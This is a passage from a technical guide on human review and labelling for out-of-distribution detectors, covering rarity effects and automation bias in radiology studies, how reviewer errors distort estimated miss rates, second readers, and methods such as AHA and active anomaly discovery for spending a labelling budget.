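Caruso and colleagues found larger shifts when people learned after every image whether they had been right, perhaps because the feedback nearly always confirmed that there was nothing to find. Without feedback, the shift can go the other way, and people sorting single items into categories may start putting more borderline items into a category as it becomes rarer. Reviewing scans involves both searching and sorting, so when OOD inputs are rare, reviewers could either overlook them or mistake ordinary scans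 for them.

### Attention in long queues

Because most flagged inputs are false alarms, reviewers see long runs of ordinary ones. *Using Eye Movements to Understand how Security Screeners Search for Threats* (2019) describes experiments in which, as targets became rarer, people looked at fewer objects per image and decided more quickly that no target was present.

Making people search more carefully is difficult. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) lists several attempts that failed to remove the effect: showing people which parts of an image they had not yet looked at, filming them during the search, and making them wait before answering.

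These experiments varied how often targets appeared, not how long people worked, so they provide little evidence about tiredness. In Evans and colleagues' laboratory session, radiologists read 100 mammograms in about three hours and still missed fewer cancers than in the clinic. Long sessions may do less harm when targets appear often.

### Following the machine

Reviewers also tend to accept a machine's wrong suggestions, which researchers call automation bias. In *Automation bias in action*, Taib, Partridge and colleagues (2026) asked ten readers from the British breast-screening programme, with a median of 14 years' experience, to read 60 mammograms without AI and then again with it six weeks later. For the 14 cancers the AI failed to mark, the median share they caught fell from 71% without AI to 39% with it. They also looked at slightly fewer points per second in these images with AI.

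False marks did not have the same effect. Of the 14 normal mammograms in the test that the AI had wrongly marked, readers correctly cleared a median of 39% with AI and 21% without it. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* (2026) shows one normal mammogram on which six of the ten readers marked a suspicious area without AI, but only two with it. The AI's marks may have drawn attention away from other areas that readers would have found suspicious.

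The AI was wrong about 28 of the 60 mammograms, far more often than a useful product would be, so the experiment does not show how many cancers readers would miss in practice. But it suggests a danger for audits, where the detector has accepted every input and reviewers who know this may look less closely.

In *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch, Chen and colleagues (2023) tested whether experience protects against automation bias. They gave 27 radiologists suggestions from a supposed AI system about how suspicious each mammogram was. The first ten suggestions were right, which gave the radiologists reason to trust the system. Twelve of the next 40 were wrong. The table shows the share of mammograms the radiologists rated correctly.

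| Radiologists' experience | Suggestion right | Suggestion wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience reduced the effect but did not remove it. *Augmentation or erosion?* (2026), a review of AI in clinical reasoning, cautions that these figures come from simulated advice with a high error rate and do not apply directly to practice.

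Subtler errors had a smaller effect in an experiment in Milan. AuntMinnieEurope's *AI can mislead radiologists* (2026) reports that researchers secretly changed 30% of an AI's recommendations by one category and showed them to six radiologists. The radiologists followed the altered advice in about a third of cases, according to AuntMinnieEurope's *Women's Imaging Insider*.

*Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* (2025) describes a test on brain scans in which the AI's false marks did not sway very experienced readers. When the AI wrongly marked an aneurysm (a bulge in a blood vessel), the share of scans that inexperienced readers called unremarkable fell from 63% to 23%. For very experienced readers, it stayed at 63%. Each figure is based on only 30 readings.

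A reviewer can give the right label and still take the wrong action. In *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates* (2026), trainee radiologists chose both a category and a plan for each patient. When the AI's estimate was wrong, they changed the plan to follow it in 19% of the cases they had categorised correctly. A builder who checks only the labels would miss these errors.

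AI advice can still improve reviewers' work overall. Radiologists in *Influence of AI Decision Support on Radiologists' Performance and Visual Search* (2025) had a higher average AUROC with AI on 150 mammograms, half of which showed cancer. Results were mixed in Al-Bazzaz and colleagues' study. AI reduced the share of healthy women recalled from 33% to 14%, but with it the radiologists missed 39 cancers they had found without it, and found only 16 they had missed without it.

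### Disagreement among experts

Experts can disagree even when they see the same image and no machine advises them. The radiologists in Evans and colleagues' hospital missed 15 of the inserted cancers. When six readers looked for these 15 in the laboratory, they all found the same seven but disagreed on each of the other eight.

Some of this disagreement comes from unclear labelling rules, but reviewers also have different personal thresholds. *Evaluating Artificial Intelligence as a First-Pass Reader in Fundus Photograph Screening* (2026) reports that retina specialists rarely called healthy eyes diseased but varied more in how much disease they caught. Reviewers also differ in how readily they defer to a machine. In Al-Bazzaz and colleagues' study, the radiologists who read first withdrew 30% of their mildly suspicious findings after seeing the AI's result, while the second reader withdrew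 48%.

A detector's estimated miss rate therefore depends partly on who reads the audit. The estimate may change if a less cautious radiologist replaces a cautious one, even though the detector is the same.

### A wrong answer about a school bus

A reviewer's wrong answer can also undo a machine's safe response. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) describes such a case in a preliminary account, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026). On the morning of 12 January 2026, a school bus in Austin, Texas, stopped to pick up children, with its red lights flashing and its two stop arms extended. An empty driverless car operated by Waymo, coming the other way, was the first vehicle to stop for the bus.

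The car then sent a question to Waymo's remote assistance staff: "is this a school bus with active signals?" An agent in Michigan replied "No", and the car drove on past the bus while the stop arms were still extended. Nobody crashed. Five other vehicles passed the bus, four of them before the agent replied.

The NTSB has not yet determined the probable cause. Its account does not include the agent's reason for answering "No", what the agent could see or how much time they had, so the case isn't evidence for the rarity effect or for automation bias. The software may also have contributed to other incidents. Reuters reported in *US opens probe into 2,895 Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026) that a US regulator was examining whether an earlier software update had fixed the problem of Waymo cars passing stopped school buses.

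The question's wording would have made the answer hard to use as a label. It asked both whether the vehicle was a school bus and whether its signals were active, so a reader can't tell from "No" which part the agent got wrong. Two separate questions would have avoided this. An "unsure" option that kept the car stationary would also have given the agent a safe choice.

### How wrong labels distort the miss rate

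With a 20% audit, each OOD label from the audit counts five times in the estimated miss rate, even if it is wrong. In the workload example, the true miss rate is 40%. Reviewers see 60 OOD inputs and 495 ordinary ones among the flagged inputs, and about 8 OOD inputs and 1,881 ordinary ones in the audit.

Suppose reviewers recognise 85% of OOD inputs and wrongly label 5% of ordinary inputs as OOD. These are the expected numbers of OOD labels:

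| Group | Correct OOD labels | False OOD labels | Total | Total after weighting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 51 | 24.75 | 75.75 | 75.75 |
| Audited | 6.8 | 94.05 | 100.85 | 504.25 |

The estimated miss rate is 504.25 / (504.25 + 75.75), or 87%. Most of the error comes from the false labels in the audit, which outnumber the correct ones by almost 14 to 1. If reviewers applied no false labels and recognised 85% of the OOD inputs in each group, the estimate would be exactly 40%, because their omissions would cancel out.

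Even a small share of false labels makes a large difference:

| Ordinary inputs wrongly labelled OOD | Estimated miss rate |
|---|---|
| 0% | 40% |
| 0.1% | 46% |
| 0.5% | 60% |
| 1% | 70% |
| 5% | 87% |

These errors would cause an automatic threshold to send far more inputs to reviewers. With 5% false labels and a 5% limit on the estimated miss rate, the system could accept at most 580 of the 9,900 ordinary inputs, even if its detector separated ordinary and OOD inputs perfectly.

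Reviewers can also make the detector look too good. Suppose they never mislabel an ordinary input, and recognise 90% of flagged OOD inputs but only 30% of audited ones. They confirm 54 flagged OOD inputs and 2.4 audited ones, which count as 12 after weighting. The estimated miss rate is 12/66, or 18%, less than half the true rate. This estimate would pass a 20% limit that has no safety margin.

Reviewers might well do worse in the audit, where OOD inputs are rarer and may look more like ordinary ones.

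### Second readers

A second reader can catch some of these mistakes, but the result depends on how the builder combines the two labels. The table applies several rules to both examples, assuming that readers make mistakes independently. The true miss rate is still 40%.

| Who must label an input OOD | Estimate with 5% false labels | Estimate with 30% recognised in the audit |
|---|---|---|
| One reader | 87% | 18% |
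| Either of two readers | 90% | 26% |
| Both of two readers | 54% | 7% |
| All of three readers | 41% | 2% |

Requiring reviewers to agree removes false labels but makes overlooked inputs a bigger problem. So before choosing a rule, builders need to know which mistake their reviewers make more often.

The reviewing time also differs. If both readers must agree, the second has to check only the inputs that the first labelled OOD, which would be about 177 a day in the first example, or six hours of work. If either reader's label is enough, the second has to check everything that the first labelled ordinary, which nearly doubles the reviewing time.

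Real readers' mistakes are not fully independent. *Evaluating Artificial Intelligence as a First-Pass Reader in Fundus Photograph Screening* points out that an arbiter can correct an AI's error only if the human readers don't share it. Two radiologists who have never seen a particular disease may both mistake a scan of it for a healthy one.

Discussion doesn't always help either. In Al-Bazzaz and colleagues' study, at least one radiologist flagged 444 mammograms when reading without AI, and two radiologists then discussed each of these. They dropped 13, 11 of which came from women with cancer.

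Becker and colleagues describe mixed results from experiments on whether a second reader reduces the rarity effect. People may be more willing to overrule a machine than a colleague. *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort* (2026) found that the odds of a second reader correcting a wrong first opinion were about twice as high when that opinion came from an AI. But final accuracy was lower with the AI as first reader (80.8% against 85.0%), because the AI raised more false alarms. To keep the readers independent, a builder should hide the first reader's label from the second.

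### Hiding the detector's verdict

An AI's suggestion can't influence a judgment that reviewers make before seeing it. *Smart Lies and Sharp Eyes* (2026), a review of AI in cancer pathology, recommends that pathologists make an independent reading before the AI's output appears. Pesapane's *What should we teach radiology residents now that the algorithm reads too?* (2026) calls this the least resource-intensive protection available against anchoring on someone else's answer.

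Reviewers who answer first may still change a correct answer after seeing the AI's. A builder can store both of the reviewer's answers, using the first to estimate the miss rate and the second to decide what happens to the input. The AI's advice may then improve the decision without affecting the estimate.

The software must also hide indirect clues to the detector's verdict. In a breast-screening programme described in *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (2025), the worklist showed which examinations the AI had judged normal. Some radiologists read all of those in one application, then switched to another for the rest. A review queue called "audit" would reveal the detector's verdict in the same way.

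Mixing flagged and audited inputs in random order would remove that clue. Reviewers would probably then recognise a more similar share of the OOD inputs in each group, so more of their misses would cancel out in the estimate. But only 2.8% of the mixed queue would be OOD, compared with 11% of the flagged queue, so reviewers might overlook more of the flagged OOD inputs, which are the ones they could have kept from getting a wrong answer.

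### Counting the unsure cases

An "unsure" label lets reviewers avoid guessing, but each unsure label in the audit counts five times, which widens the range of possible miss rates. Suppose reviewers confirm that 60 flagged inputs and 8 audited inputs are OOD, and mark another 10 audited inputs as unsure. If all 10 are ordinary, the estimated miss rate is 40%. If all 10 are OOD, it is (18 × 5) / (18 × 5 + 60), or 60%.

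Resolving those 10 cases, through a specialist or further tests, would narrow this range more than rereading hundreds of clearly ordinary inputs. Reviewers might also overuse the label to avoid difficult decisions, so the builder should track how often each reviewer chooses it.

### Inserting known cases

Another remedy is to insert inputs whose correct labels the builder knows. Airports do this with threat image projection, which adds a fictitious gun or explosive to a real bag's X-ray. Screeners who detect it learn immediately that it was artificial. Becker and colleagues write that many countries require the system, mainly for training and for monitoring individual screeners.

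Researchers tested whether inserting targets helps people find other targets. In their first experiment, 102 students searched for a letter T among Ls, and a T appeared in 10% of the displays. Adding displays with a known T, followed by feedback, helped the students find more of the other Ts without noticeably increasing false alarms.

In the second experiment, students searched for both T and O. When every inserted target was the same letter, they found that letter more often but did no better on the other one. Eye tracking in a third experiment showed that people looked first at shapes resembling the more frequently inserted letter. Inserting synthetic Alzheimer's scans might therefore help radiologists notice Alzheimer's disease without helping them notice an unexpected condition.

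*Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* (2017) describes seven attempts by Wolfe and colleagues to improve searches for rare targets. Only short bursts of frequent targets with feedback worked, and these also increased false alarms. In an audit, even a small increase in false labels could harm the estimate more than the extra detections improve it. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* (2016) found that inserting known cases caught no more cancers than having two people screen each image.

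A reviewer's score on inserted cases may not predict how well they find real ones. Becker and colleagues' results suggest that a screener could do well on inserted guns and still miss a threat that the system never inserts, though they did not test this directly. Artificial images may also contain traces that reviewers learn to recognise. Evans and colleagues avoided that problem by inserting real mammograms from past patients. A builder could similarly insert past OOD inputs with confirmed labels, and compare reviewers' scores on them with their scores on live inputs whose correct labels become known later.

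The builder can also use inserted cases to estimate how often reviewers make mistakes. It takes about 80 OOD cases to measure a recognition rate near 30% to within ten percentage points, with 95% confidence. Adding all of them to one day's audit would raise the share of OOD inputs from 0.4% to 4.5% and could change the behaviour the builder wants to measure. Spreading them over 30 days would raise the share to only about 0.6%.

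If the builder knows the share s of OOD inputs that reviewers recognise and the share e of ordinary inputs that they mislabel, the true share of OOD inputs in a group is

true share = (share labelled OOD − e) / (s − e)

Applying this separately to the flagged and audited inputs corrects the estimated miss rate, but only if e is known very precisely. In the example with 5% false labels, a builder who believed e was 4.5% would get a corrected miss rate of 61%, and one who believed it was 5.5% would get a negative number of missed inputs. Measuring e to within half a percentage point would take about 7,300 inputs known to be ordinary. Using second readers is usually a more practical remedy for false labels.

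### Legal duties

Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires providers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, stay aware of automation bias, and override or stop the system. For some remote identification systems, such as facial recognition, at least two people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, with some exceptions. The article does not set a maximum miss rate.

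Under the Act's original timetable, these duties apply from 2 August 2026 for listed high-risk uses and from 2 August 2027 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed delaying these dates to no later than 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028, respectively. Builders should check the amended text for the date that applies to their system.

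## Spending a labelling budget

In the workload example, reading one day's 10,000 inputs would take 333 hours, so the builder has to choose which ones reviewers label. The best choice depends on what the labels are for.

| Inputs to label | Main advantage | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Highest scores | Reviewers find many OOD inputs quickly | The detector already catches most of them |
| Scores near the threshold | Labels show where to move the threshold | Most of the inputs may be ordinary |
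| Random sample | Labels give an unbiased estimate of the miss rate | Reviewers find few OOD inputs if these are rare |
| Scores where known and unknown classes are equally common | Each label tells the detector something its score could not | The builder first has to find those scores |

### How AHA chooses inputs

The last option comes from Bai, Zhang and Nowak (2024), in *AHA*, who wanted labels that would improve the classifier and the detector together. They describe the deployment distribution as a mixture:

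P_wild = (1 − π_c − π_s) P_in + π_c P_covariate + π_s P_semantic

Here π_c is the share of inputs with covariate shift, such as tumour scans from a new scanner, and π_s is the share with semantic shift, such as Alzheimer's scans. The builder doesn't know either share.

Labels are most useful at the score where the two kinds of shifted input are equally common. At much higher scores nearly every label would be "OOD", and at much lower scores almost none would be. Reviewers can't locate this point exactly, because they label a tumour scan "tumour" whichever scanner produced it. AHA therefore looks for the score λ* at which inputs from unknown classes are as common as all inputs from known classes:

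(1 − π_c − π_s) p_in(λ*) + π_c p_covariate(λ*) = π_s p_semantic(λ*)

Each p is the density of the scores in one group. If few ordinary inputs score that high, the two definitions nearly agree. The method has five steps:

1. The existing detector scores a stored set of unlabelled deployment inputs.
2. Reviewers label an input drawn at random from a search interval, which at first contains every score.
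3. The method uses the labels so far to shrink the interval around λ*, and repeats these two steps until it has spent half the budget.
4. Reviewers spend the other half on inputs closest to λ*, with equal numbers above and below it.
5. The builder retrains the classifier on the original data and the newly labelled inputs from known classes, and trains the detector to separate the original data from the inputs labelled OOD.

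For each possible threshold, AHA counts the known-class labels below it and subtracts the number of OOD labels below it. The best threshold has the largest difference. An ordinary binary search would discard half the interval after each answer. Because some OOD inputs score below λ* and some known-class inputs score above it, a single answer could discard the half that contains λ*.

For example, suppose ten labelled inputs, in order of rising score, are known, known, OOD, known, known, OOD, OOD, known, OOD and OOD. The difference is largest just after the fifth input, where four of the inputs so far are known and one is OOD.

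Bai and colleagues compared the choices using CIFAR-10 as the ordinary data. The simulated deployment data was 40% CIFAR-10 photographs with added noise, 30% textures and 30% unaltered photographs. Each method had 500 labels. All miss rates in this section are measured at a 5% false-alarm rate.

| Inputs labelled | Unaltered | Noisy | Textures | Miss rate | Accuracy on noisy images |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
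| Highest scores | 0 | 87 | 413 | 8.5% | 85.4% |
| Near the threshold | 67 | 263 | 170 | 9.5% | 87.6% |
| AHA | 17 | 219 | 264 | 4.7% | 88.8% |

Labelling the examples with the highest scores used most of the labels on textures. Searching for λ* raised the miss rate only slightly, since a version given λ* in advance still missed 4.8%.

### How much the choice matters

AHA's advantage was largest at moderate budgets. In the same test, AHA with 500 labels did slightly better than labelling the 1,000 highest scores.

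| Labels | Miss rate, highest scores | Miss rate, AHA |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 17.6% | 14.8% |
| 500 | 8.5% | 4.7% |
| 1,000 | 5.4% | 3.2% |
| 2,000 | 2.6% | 2.0% |

The score used to rank the inputs can matter as much as the region chosen. *Out-of-Distribution Learning with Human Feedback* (Bai, Du and colleagues, 2025) simply labelled the highest-scoring inputs, but ranked them with a score computed from the classifier's gradients. With 1,000 labels and a mixture containing 10% textures, its detector missed 4.9% of textures. AHA missed 5.6% with the same kind of score and mixture, and random labelling missed 9.5%.

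Differences of one or two percentage points mean little, because the two projects reported miss rates of 7.5% and 10.9% in what appears to be the same test. Both had labelled the 1,000 inputs with the highest energy scores.

Labelling examples near the threshold failed badly when the budget was small. With 100 labels, Bai and colleagues found only six textures this way and missed 41.7% of textures afterwards. When they labelled the 100 highest-scoring examples instead, they found 43 textures and missed 22.2% afterwards.

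These mixtures contained far more OOD inputs than many real systems receive, and AHA's advantage over labelling the highest-scoring inputs shrank from 2.2 points with 30% textures to about one point with 10%. This may be because, as OOD inputs become rarer, the score at which they are as common as ordinary inputs moves closer to the top. Suppose the scores of ordinary and OOD inputs follow equally wide bell curves two standard deviations apart, and 1% of inputs are OOD. The two groups are then equally common at 3.3 standard deviations above the ordinary mean, and only about 15 of 10,000 inputs score higher. Labelling a few hundred inputs around that point would therefore cover almost the same inputs as labelling the highest scores.

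The timing of labels can also matter. *WISE-ATTA* (2026) describes a method for choosing which batches of deployment inputs to label while a classifier adapts to covariate shift. The method did better than labelling random or evenly spaced batches. Labelling 20% of the batches reduced the error on ImageNet-R from 58.0% to 53.9%, and labelling 60% worked nearly as well as labelling all of them. A builder could therefore buy labels in stages and stop when another stage brings little improvement.

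AHA's search changes each input's chance of selection as it goes, so its labels can't replace the random audit sample.

### Training on unlabelled deployment inputs

A builder can also train on deployment inputs without labelling any. *LoD* (2025) points out that these inputs are free to collect and include the OOD inputs the system encounters, while outliers collected elsewhere may not match them. But nobody has marked which ones are OOD. Du and *Medix* (2025) both describe such data as a mixture of inputs from the same distribution as the training data and an unknown share of OOD inputs.

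WOODS (Katz-Samuels et al., 2022) trains the detector to flag as many deployment inputs as possible while limiting the false-alarm rate on stored ordinary inputs and keeping the classifier accurate. Once the false-alarm rate reaches its limit, the detector can flag more inputs only by catching more of the OOD ones.

This signal is strong when OOD inputs are common. If 20% of 10,000 inputs are OOD, reducing the miss rate from 40% to 10% adds 600 flagged inputs. If only 1% are OOD, it adds 30, barely more than the chance variation of about 23 in the number flagged.

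Du's method, Separate And Learn (SAL), first picks out likely outliers. It calculates how each deployment input would change the classifier's weights if the classifier's own prediction were the correct label. This change is the gradient ∇ℓ(x). SAL then scores each input as

τ(x) = ⟨∇ℓ(x) − ∇̄, v⟩²

where ∇̄ is the average gradient for ordinary training data and v is the direction in which the deployment gradients differ most from that average. Inputs with a large τ become candidate outliers, and SAL trains a detector to separate them from the ordinary data.

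The method works only if the outliers have enough influence on v. If ordinary and OOD gradients vary along different directions, the OOD gradients have to be about twice as large as the ordinary ones to determine v at a base rate of 20%, and about ten times as large at a base rate of 1%.

Both methods also need the ordinary part of the mixture to match the training data. If a hospital installs a new scanner, tumour scans from it may look like outliers, and the detector will learn to flag them. SCONE, published a year after WOODS, allows for covariate shift in the mixture. Bai and colleagues tested all but SAL on CIFAR-10 with five OOD datasets. In their main tests, half of the deployment images were noisy CIFAR-10 photographs. The table gives averages over the five datasets and adds AHA's results from its own tests.

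| Method | Human labels | Miss rate | Accuracy on noisy images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Energy score, no deployment data | 0 | 32.9% | 75.1% |
| Outlier exposure on deployment data | 0 | 12.2% | 41.3% |
| Energy training on deployment data | 0 | 8.8% | 31.1% |
| WOODS | 0 | 14.8% | 69.2% |
| SCONE | 0 | 19.3% | 84.1% |
| Highest gradient scores | 1,000 | 4.2% | 89.9% |
| AHA | 1,000 | 3.5% | 90.0% |

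Both projects emphasise their improvement over SCONE, but three methods that used no human labels missed fewer OOD inputs than SCONE. Those three were much worse at classifying noisy images. Outlier exposure, for example, treated every deployment image as an outlier, so it trained the classifier to be uncertain about noisy cars and dogs. Human labels helped most clearly in separating unfamiliar-looking members of known classes from members of unknown classes.

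These comparisons favour labelling in two ways. The labels were the images' true classes, so the simulated reviewers never made mistakes. The test outliers also came from the same dataset as the outliers in the deployment data. As Lee and Kang's experiments showed, a detector can do well on an OOD dataset it has trained on and much worse on a new one.

### Letting an analyst re-rank the queue

Sometimes the goal of labelling is to find as many interesting cases as possible. Das, Wong and colleagues (2016) developed active anomaly discovery for this purpose in *Incorporating Expert Feedback into Active Anomaly Discovery*. They start from the observation that statistical outliers are often not the anomalies an expert is looking for.

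*Real-bogus scores for active anomaly detection* (2024) describes a common version of the method. It begins with an isolation forest, a collection of decision trees that cut the data at random and give a high score to points that a few cuts can isolate. The method then repeats three steps until the analyst has used up the budget:

1. The analyst looks at the input with the highest score and answers "anomaly" or "not an anomaly".
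2. The method changes the weights of the forest's parts to agree as well as possible with all the answers so far.
3. It scores all the inputs again, which changes the order of the queue.

Two hypothetical detectors for brain scans show how re-weighting works. One responds to motion blur and the other to tissue loss. A blurred healthy scan scores 0.9 and 0.1 on them, and an Alzheimer's scan scores 0.2 and 0.7. With equal weights, the blurred scan ranks first, with 0.50 against 0.45. If the radiologist labels it "not an anomaly" and the weights move to 0.3 and 0.7, the Alzheimer's scan ranks first, with 0.55 against 0.34.

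Later work kept this basic approach. *Incorporating Feedback into Tree-based Anomaly Detection* (2017) reports that yes-or-no feedback significantly improved an isolation forest. In *Feedback-Guided Anomaly Discovery via Online Optimization* (2018), Siddiqui, Fern and colleagues also re-ranked the queue after every answer. Astronomers use such methods to search large surveys. *SNAD* (2026) describes a project that still uses active anomaly discovery alongside a newer method of its own.

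The first few labels may not help. In a test described in *Astronomaly* (2020), the ranking began to improve only after about 30 labels. *Real-bogus scores for active anomaly detection*, which gave the expert 100 objects per run, found that results also depended on the random choices used to build the forest.

The test in *Astronomaly* also shows a danger for safety-critical uses. One class of anomaly ranked highest at first, but it dropped out of the top of the list after the user marked it as boring and the model was retrained. An astronomer wants this, but in a hospital, a radiologist who dismisses a run of blurred scans could push a blurred scan of an unknown disease far down the queue.

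### When labelled anomalies make detection worse

Reviewers' labels cover only the kinds of outlier that have already turned up. *Understanding the Effect of Bias in Deep Anomaly Detection* (Ye, Chen and Zheng, 2021) tested whether such labels can make a detector worse at finding other kinds.

They compared two detectors trained only on normal data with four related versions that also trained on labelled anomalies. They used three datasets: pictures of clothing, satellite data and radio signals. In each test, one class was normal, one other class supplied the labelled anomalies, and the remaining classes served as new anomalies. All detectors were set to the same target false-alarm rate, so any change in the share of anomalies caught came from the labels.

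| Normal data | Labelled anomalies | Effect on the share caught |
|---|---|---|
| Tops | Shirts, which look like tops | Much higher for pullovers; unchanged or much lower for classes unlike shirts, such as boots |
| Tops | Sneakers, which do not | 80% or more for sneakers, sandals, boots and bags; little change for other classes |
| Tops | Shirts and sneakers | Higher for most classes, lower for trousers |
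| Normal radio signals | One kind of narrow-band misuse, similar to normal signals | From almost 0 to over 93% for narrow-band misuse; down by more than 50% for wide-band misuse |

The labels therefore did the most harm when the labelled anomalies resembled normal data and the new anomalies did not resemble the labelled ones. Ye and colleagues explain that separating similar classes requires a large change to the score, which affects other anomalies unevenly. The false-alarm limit probably contributes too. When the detector wrongly flags tops that look like shirts, those errors count towards the limit and leave less room for false alarms elsewhere.

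This result is awkward for anyone choosing to label inputs near the boundary, because near-OOD inputs are the ones that most resemble ordinary data. Combining two kinds of anomaly reduced the problem but did not remove it, as the result for trousers shows.

*Reimagining Anomalies* (2024) reports a similar failure with coloured digits. The normal data consisted of red digits and the digit one in any colour. A detector trained only on blue anomalies reached an AUROC of 75% across all kinds of anomaly, while one trained by outlier exposure reached 98%. The first detector had probably learned to detect blue. The extra misses that Yamada and colleagues saw in ASAT after the OOD source changed fit this pattern.

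One remedy is to make the labelled examples more varied. *Effectiveness of Tree-based Ensembles for Anomaly Discovery* (2019) describes taking the highest-ranked inputs, such as the top 15, and asking a reviewer to label the five that overlap least in their features. This avoids using all five labels on near-copies of one anomaly, but it can't add kinds of anomaly that rank low.

Another option is to keep the old detector running beside the retrained one and flag an input if either detector flags it. To keep total false alarms at 5% or less, each detector could have a limit of 2.5%. On the equal bell curves two standard deviations apart, this stricter limit raises the old detector's miss rate from 36% to 48%. That is a substantial increase, but it protects the system if the retrained detector now misses nearly all outliers of some kinds.

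### AI models as reviewers

An AI model could label far more inputs than people can, and it doesn't get tired, but the evidence so far better supports using one to screen inputs than to make the final decision. Farahat's language model missed more than half of the remote jobs, and in the breast-screening study of second readers, final accuracy was lower when an AI read first. Neither study involved OOD detection, and newer models may do better. *Few-Shot Graph Out-of-Distribution Detection with LLMs* (2025) applies language models to OOD detection in networks of linked items, but still sets aside a budget for human labels.

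High overall accuracy would not be enough, because the AI reviewer may fail on the same inputs as the detector. This is likely if both rely on the same pre-trained network or similar training data. Suppose 100 OOD inputs arrive, the detector misses 40, and the reviewer recognises 70 of the 100 without ever mislabelling an ordinary input.

| AI reviewer's mistakes | Recognised among 60 flagged | Recognised among 40 missed | Estimated miss rate |
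|---|---|---|---|
| Unrelated to the detector's | 42 | 28 | 40% |
| All on inputs the detector missed | 60 | 10 | 14% |

The true miss rate is 40% in both cases. A builder can't determine which case applies from the studies of job postings and breast screening or from an ordinary accuracy test. To find out, people would have to label a random sample of accepted inputs and check how many of the OOD ones the AI had recognised.

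AI reviewers look more useful for finding outliers than for measuring the miss rate. In the workload example with a 1% base rate, an AI could read all 9,445 accepted inputs. If it recognised 75% of the 40 missed OOD inputs and wrongly flagged 1% of the ordinary ones, people would have about 124 inputs to check. Checking them would take about four hours and find 30 OOD inputs, whereas the 20% random audit would take 63 hours and find 8. The builder would still need some random checks to learn about the ten OOD inputs the AI missed.

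A builder who pays for human labels might receive an AI model's errors if nothing checks the labellers' effort. *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox* (2026) notes that labellers may rely on AI assistance, so the quality of their labels depends on how much effort their pay encourages. It proposes basing payment partly on sentinel items, which check their effort.

### More synthetic outliers or more labels?

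Suppose a factory and a hospital each have $10,000 to improve a detector that misses 40% of OOD inputs and has a 5% false-alarm rate. Both systems receive 10,000 inputs a day and have saved the recent ones. The same few defects appear month after month in 5% of the factory camera's pictures. Unfamiliar conditions appear in only 0.1% of the scans sent to the hospital's brain-scan classifier, and these conditions keep changing.

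The prices and effects here are assumptions. A label on a flagged input costs $2, for two minutes of work at $60 an hour. A family of synthetic outliers costs $2,500: $1,500 for people to write prompts and check samples, and $1,000 for 10,000 images at 10 cents each. The $10,000 budget therefore buys either 5,000 labels or four families. The comparison covers the next 180 days.

| | Factory | Hospital |
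|---|---|---|
| OOD inputs a day | 500 | 10 |
| Real outliers among 5,000 labels | about 1,935 | about 59 |
| Days of recorded inputs needed | 6.5 | 10 |
| Days that the labels stay relevant | 180 | 30 |
| Fall in miss rate from labels | 30 points | 20 points |
| Share of OOD inputs that the synthetic families represent | 100% | 50% |
| Fall in miss rate on those inputs from synthetic outliers | 15 points | 15 points |
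| Misses avoided by labels | 27,000 | 60 |
| Misses avoided by synthetic outliers | 13,500 | 135 |

Each total is the number of OOD inputs per day multiplied by the number of days, the share represented and the fall in the miss rate. For example, labels prevent 10 × 30 × 0.20 = 60 misses at the hospital.

The factory should buy labels because real defects are easy to find there and a label from this month will still be useful in five months. Buying labels would be the wrong choice if the defects changed so often that labels stayed relevant for fewer than 90 days.

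More expensive labels could also reverse this result, but only if the price rose a lot. If each label required a $50 laboratory test, the factory could afford 200 labels and would find about 77 defects. Labelling would still be the better use of the budget if it lowered the miss rate by more than 15 percentage points. That is plausible for uniform defects, since the 100 labels that included 43 textures lowered the miss rate on textures to 22%, from 53% with the energy score alone.

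The hospital should buy synthetic outliers, unless one of these conditions holds:

- The synthetic families represent less than about 22% of the conditions that arrive.
- Each condition keeps appearing for more than about 68 days after reviewers label it.
- Synthetic outliers lower the miss rate on the conditions they represent by less than about 7 points.

The last condition is a real possibility, because some generators made detection worse in earlier tests. The hospital should test the retrained detector on whatever real outliers it has before using it.

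Cheaper labels alone would not help the hospital much. If an AI model read every scan for one cent and radiologists checked its findings, each confirmed outlier would cost about $42 instead of about $170, assuming the AI was as accurate as in the screening example. But spending the whole $10,000 that way would take about a month of scans, and many of the conditions would have changed by then.

Even the better choice costs the hospital about $74 for each miss avoided, compared with 37 cents at the factory. The hospital might accept that price if a missed disease is dangerous enough. It should also keep some radiologists' time for reviewing live scans, because the builder can use a single confirmed case of an unexpected condition to choose which family of synthetic outliers to generate next.
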